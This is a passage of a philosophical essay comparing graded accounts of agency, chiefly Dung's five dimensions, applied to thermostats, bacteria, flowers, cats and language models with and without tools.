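Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that Abel's view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. They also reject definitions that rely on behaviour alone. A strong poker player may lose because of bad cards, so what she did on one evening doesn't show what she is capable of. Systems with quite different internal mechanisms can also perform equally well.

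The poker example shows that one evening is too little evidence, but somebody who watched her for a year would learn a lot. The point about mechanisms is stronger, but it doesn't show which mechanisms matter. For this, Kagan and colleagues turn to the thermostat. They say some behavioural accounts would count a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent, but they think most people would "intuitively" refuse to call a thermostat "a true agent". They cite no survey, and people do say that a thermostat is trying to keep the room warm, whether or not they mean it. If most people would refuse, that is the kind of evidence Dung's faithfulness condition requires. The paper sets out to replace vague criteria with measurable ones, but at this crucial point it depends on what ordinary people would say.

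Their own proposal sorts systems by how they process information. Class I systems have no memory and only pass on their input, perhaps making it larger or smaller, so an observer could work out the input from the output, apart from random noise. Class II systems transform their input irreversibly, but the transformation stays fixed. In Class III systems, the transformation changes as a result of what the system has done. Only Class III systems can be agents, although belonging to Class III doesn't guarantee it.

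Kagan and colleagues put ordinary on/off thermostats in Class I. But if all we know is that the heating is on, we can't tell whether the room is at 19 degrees or at 5, so by their own description the thermostat should be in Class II. They do list "Bang Bang" thermostats there, which is what engineers call controllers that switch fully on or off. The slip doesn't affect their conclusion, since neither class can contain an agent, but it suggests that the conclusion relies more on intuition about thermostats than on the measurements.

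### Dung's five dimensions

Dung describes five ways in which systems can have more or less agency, instead of looking for a single property that makes something an agent.

| Dimension | What gives a system some of it | What gives it more |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | It seeks certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them when something disturbs them | It represents how good outcomes are, and separately which actions lead to them, and chooses accordingly |
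| Autonomy | It can start being active without somebody's deliberate intervention | It relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer or its genes supplied |
| Efficacy | It can affect a physical or virtual environment while a human supervises and helps | It achieves its goals in the physical world without human help or monitoring |
| Planning | It has learned to do things for what they make possible later | It can make and carry out coherent plans over long periods |
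| Intentionality | It has beliefs and can act for reasons | It can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them |

Goal-directedness is the most basic dimension. A robot that picked all its movements at random could move without a prompt and knock things over, but Dung thinks that without any goal, its activity would have no systematic purpose. He therefore requires minimal goal-directedness for a score above zero on any other dimension. Beyond that requirement, an agent can score high on one dimension and low on another. A person with locked-in syndrome who can communicate only with her eyes is low in efficacy but may be high in every other dimension.

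A system's scores on Dung's criteria depend heavily on how people use it. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model received one request, gave one answer and kept no memory of earlier trials. *AgentFlow* (2026) gives an example of a program in which one model searches the web and can hand the job to a second, which can send e-mails. The two share a memory, and a person has to approve every e-mail. The table applies Dung's criteria to both arrangements, as well as to a calculator and a bacterium.

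| | Pocket calculator | Bacterium | Model that only answers prompts | 2026 model running with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | None | Minimal | Minimal | At least minimal |
| Autonomy | None | Minimal | None, it waits for a prompt | Some, it continues by itself once somebody has set a task |
| Efficacy | None | Some | None, it only produces text | Low to high, depending on what it may do without approval |
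| Planning | None | None, unless it learns what its actions lead to | None from text prediction alone | Some, if training taught it to take steps for the sake of later ones |
| Intentionality | None | None | Disputed | Disputed |

Several of Dung's remarks about language models describe the kind of system in the third column. He writes that ChatGPT starts acting only when prompted, that language models produce only text and so have no efficacy, and that they seem to be "mere tools". He exempts models that engineers have "augmented in some way" from the remark about efficacy, but by 2026 many systems in ordinary use fall under that exception. His example of a chatbot that can't carry knowledge between conversations doesn't fit a program with a shared memory. His remark that large language models are easiest to predict as aiming at accurate text prediction fits a model trained only to predict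 text, but a model that books a journey is easier to predict by asking what would get the traveller there.

The arrangement matters more than the date, since researchers still run models on single prompts. If the owner of the e-mail program removed the approval step, the program's efficacy would rise even though neither model had changed. The scores therefore describe a whole system in its setting, and people who ask how much agency "the model" has need to say what it is connected to.

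Dung allows one system to have more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, the model with tools has more agency than the calculator. If the model plans better than the bacterium, but the bacterium is more autonomous because nobody has to set it a task, then neither has more agency overall. This seems a strength of the account, because it is hard to see what would make either of them more of an agent overall.

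### How much mere behaviour is left

Dung holds that an account of agency should explain the difference between merely behaving and being an agent. His own account counts all living things as agents, along with chess programs and large text predictors. A thermostat apparently qualifies too, since it maintains a temperature despite disturbances, unless attributing a goal to it does too little to help predict its behavior. The things that merely behave would then include calculators, clockwork toys, rolling stones and robots that move at random. People can usually tell without a theory that these aren't agents. But the account counts both the cat and the scarlet gilia as agents.

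The account does even less to distinguish a person's actions from the rest of their behavior. It scores systems, so the patient has the same profile when the doctor taps the knee as when kicking the ball. Scoring the parts of the body separately wouldn't help, because the nerves and muscle behind the knee jerk can be said to have a goal almost as plausibly as the thermostat can. The reflex normally resists stretching, which helps hold the thigh muscle at a steady length.

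Dung could reply that his account keeps the contrast but expresses it as differences along several dimensions. Unlike the flower, the cat learns, develops new preferences and does some things as a means to others, and an adult, unlike the cat, can reflect on her reasons. When people say that the flower merely behaves, they may mean that it scores zero on planning and intentionality and almost zero on the other dimensions. The dimensions would then explain what people had noticed in more detail than a yes or no answer could.

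One can reply that this replaces the contrast with several others. Suppose someone asks whether the flower does anything in the sense that the cat does. The answer is that it does so minimally, that the cat scores higher on some dimensions, and that no particular score marks where action begins. She may reasonably feel that this doesn't answer her question. Dung also can't say that the word "agent" no longer matters, because he gives a definite condition for when it applies. On his account, it is false that the flower is not an agent.

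I think the rejoinder succeeds against Dung's threshold but not against his dimensions. He defends the threshold by arguing that the other capacities would have no purpose without goals. That shows at most that an agent needs a goal, not that having one is enough. He could keep all five dimensions, give the bacterium the same profile, and require something more before he called it an agent. If he required a learned sensitivity to what actions make possible later, which he takes from Butlin, the definition would include the cat and exclude the flower. But it would also exclude a spider that had never learned anything, which is a drawback of that requirement.

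His reason for preferring a low threshold may be that a profile tells us more than a label. But the profile would be just as informative under a higher threshold, so this can't justify calling bacteria agents. A better reason is that many biologists already call them agents, though others disagree.

The dimensions could also help with the contrast within a life if Dung applied them to stretches of behaviour. We could ask whether the person's goals guided each movement, whether it was a step in a plan, and whether she made it for a reason. The kick would score well on all three, and the knee jerk would score well on none. A habitual movement, such as changing gear while driving, would fall between them.

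### Other graded accounts

Graded accounts of agency measure different things for different purposes. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality (roughly, the range of things a system can do). It compares AlphaGo, a self-driving Waymo car, ChatGPT 3.5 and a version of Claude that can use tools. Its levels of autonomy begin with systems that can carry out a single automated task, and it warns against aiming for the highest level, at which people would lose control. These four properties are sensible things for a regulator to measure, but they do little to explain how a cat differs from a flower, which is not a question the paper sets out to answer.

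Researchers don't always use every dimension in their definition of agency. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts a definition that mentions goals, complexity, generality and limited external control, but its experiments vary only autonomy, so it uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably. This is harmless within the study, but a reader who takes its results to be about agency in general could easily go wrong. *Active Inference* (2026) criticizes AI researchers for long treating autonomy and goal-directedness as all there is to agency. It calls for a definition that is neither so human that no machine could meet it nor so simple that it fails to reflect our intuitions, which is close to Dung's demand for faithfulness.

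Bent sets a higher minimum for agency than Dung does, and thermostats don't meet it. More things therefore merely behave on Bent's account than on Dung's, but this departs from the AI textbook. Bent also divides each scale into three levels. For goals, these run from adaptive behaviour within a narrow domain to forming abstract goals.

Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, scores systems on eight dimensions, including embodiment and the coordination of their parts. His main example is a system that recommends videos and learns to maximise the time people spend watching. He scores it high on goal-directedness and coordination, low to moderate on autonomy, and very low on embodiment and reflection. People recognise agents mainly by their bodies, their self-propelled movement and their persistence over time, so they may not notice that the system is pursuing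 a goal at their expense. Crook admits that his scores are rough estimates, but his example shows that the danger comes from a particular combination of high and low scores, which a verdict on whether the system is an agent can't explain.

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, comes closest to addressing Dung's problem directly. He thinks the standard theory's great advantage is that it explains the intuitive difference between behaviour and action, but it excludes every existing AI system. He thinks broad theories such as Barandiaran's include them all, though Barandiaran would disagree. Longin therefore arranges kinds of agency on a scale between the two, each with stricter criteria than the last. One middle step would require a system to keep track of what others are trying to do and where they last saw things, as young children can before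 they fully understand beliefs.

Longin's scale is easier to use than Dung's five dimensions because it puts every kind of agency in order. But it has trouble placing systems that meet a demanding criterion and fail an easier one, such as a program that reasons well about other people's goals but does nothing until asked. And since the bottom step already counts as agency, Longin has to say whether the scale explains the difference between behaviour and action or only ranks things that already act. He could answer that action in the full sense starts at a higher step, but he would then have to say which one, and why the systems just below it merely behave.
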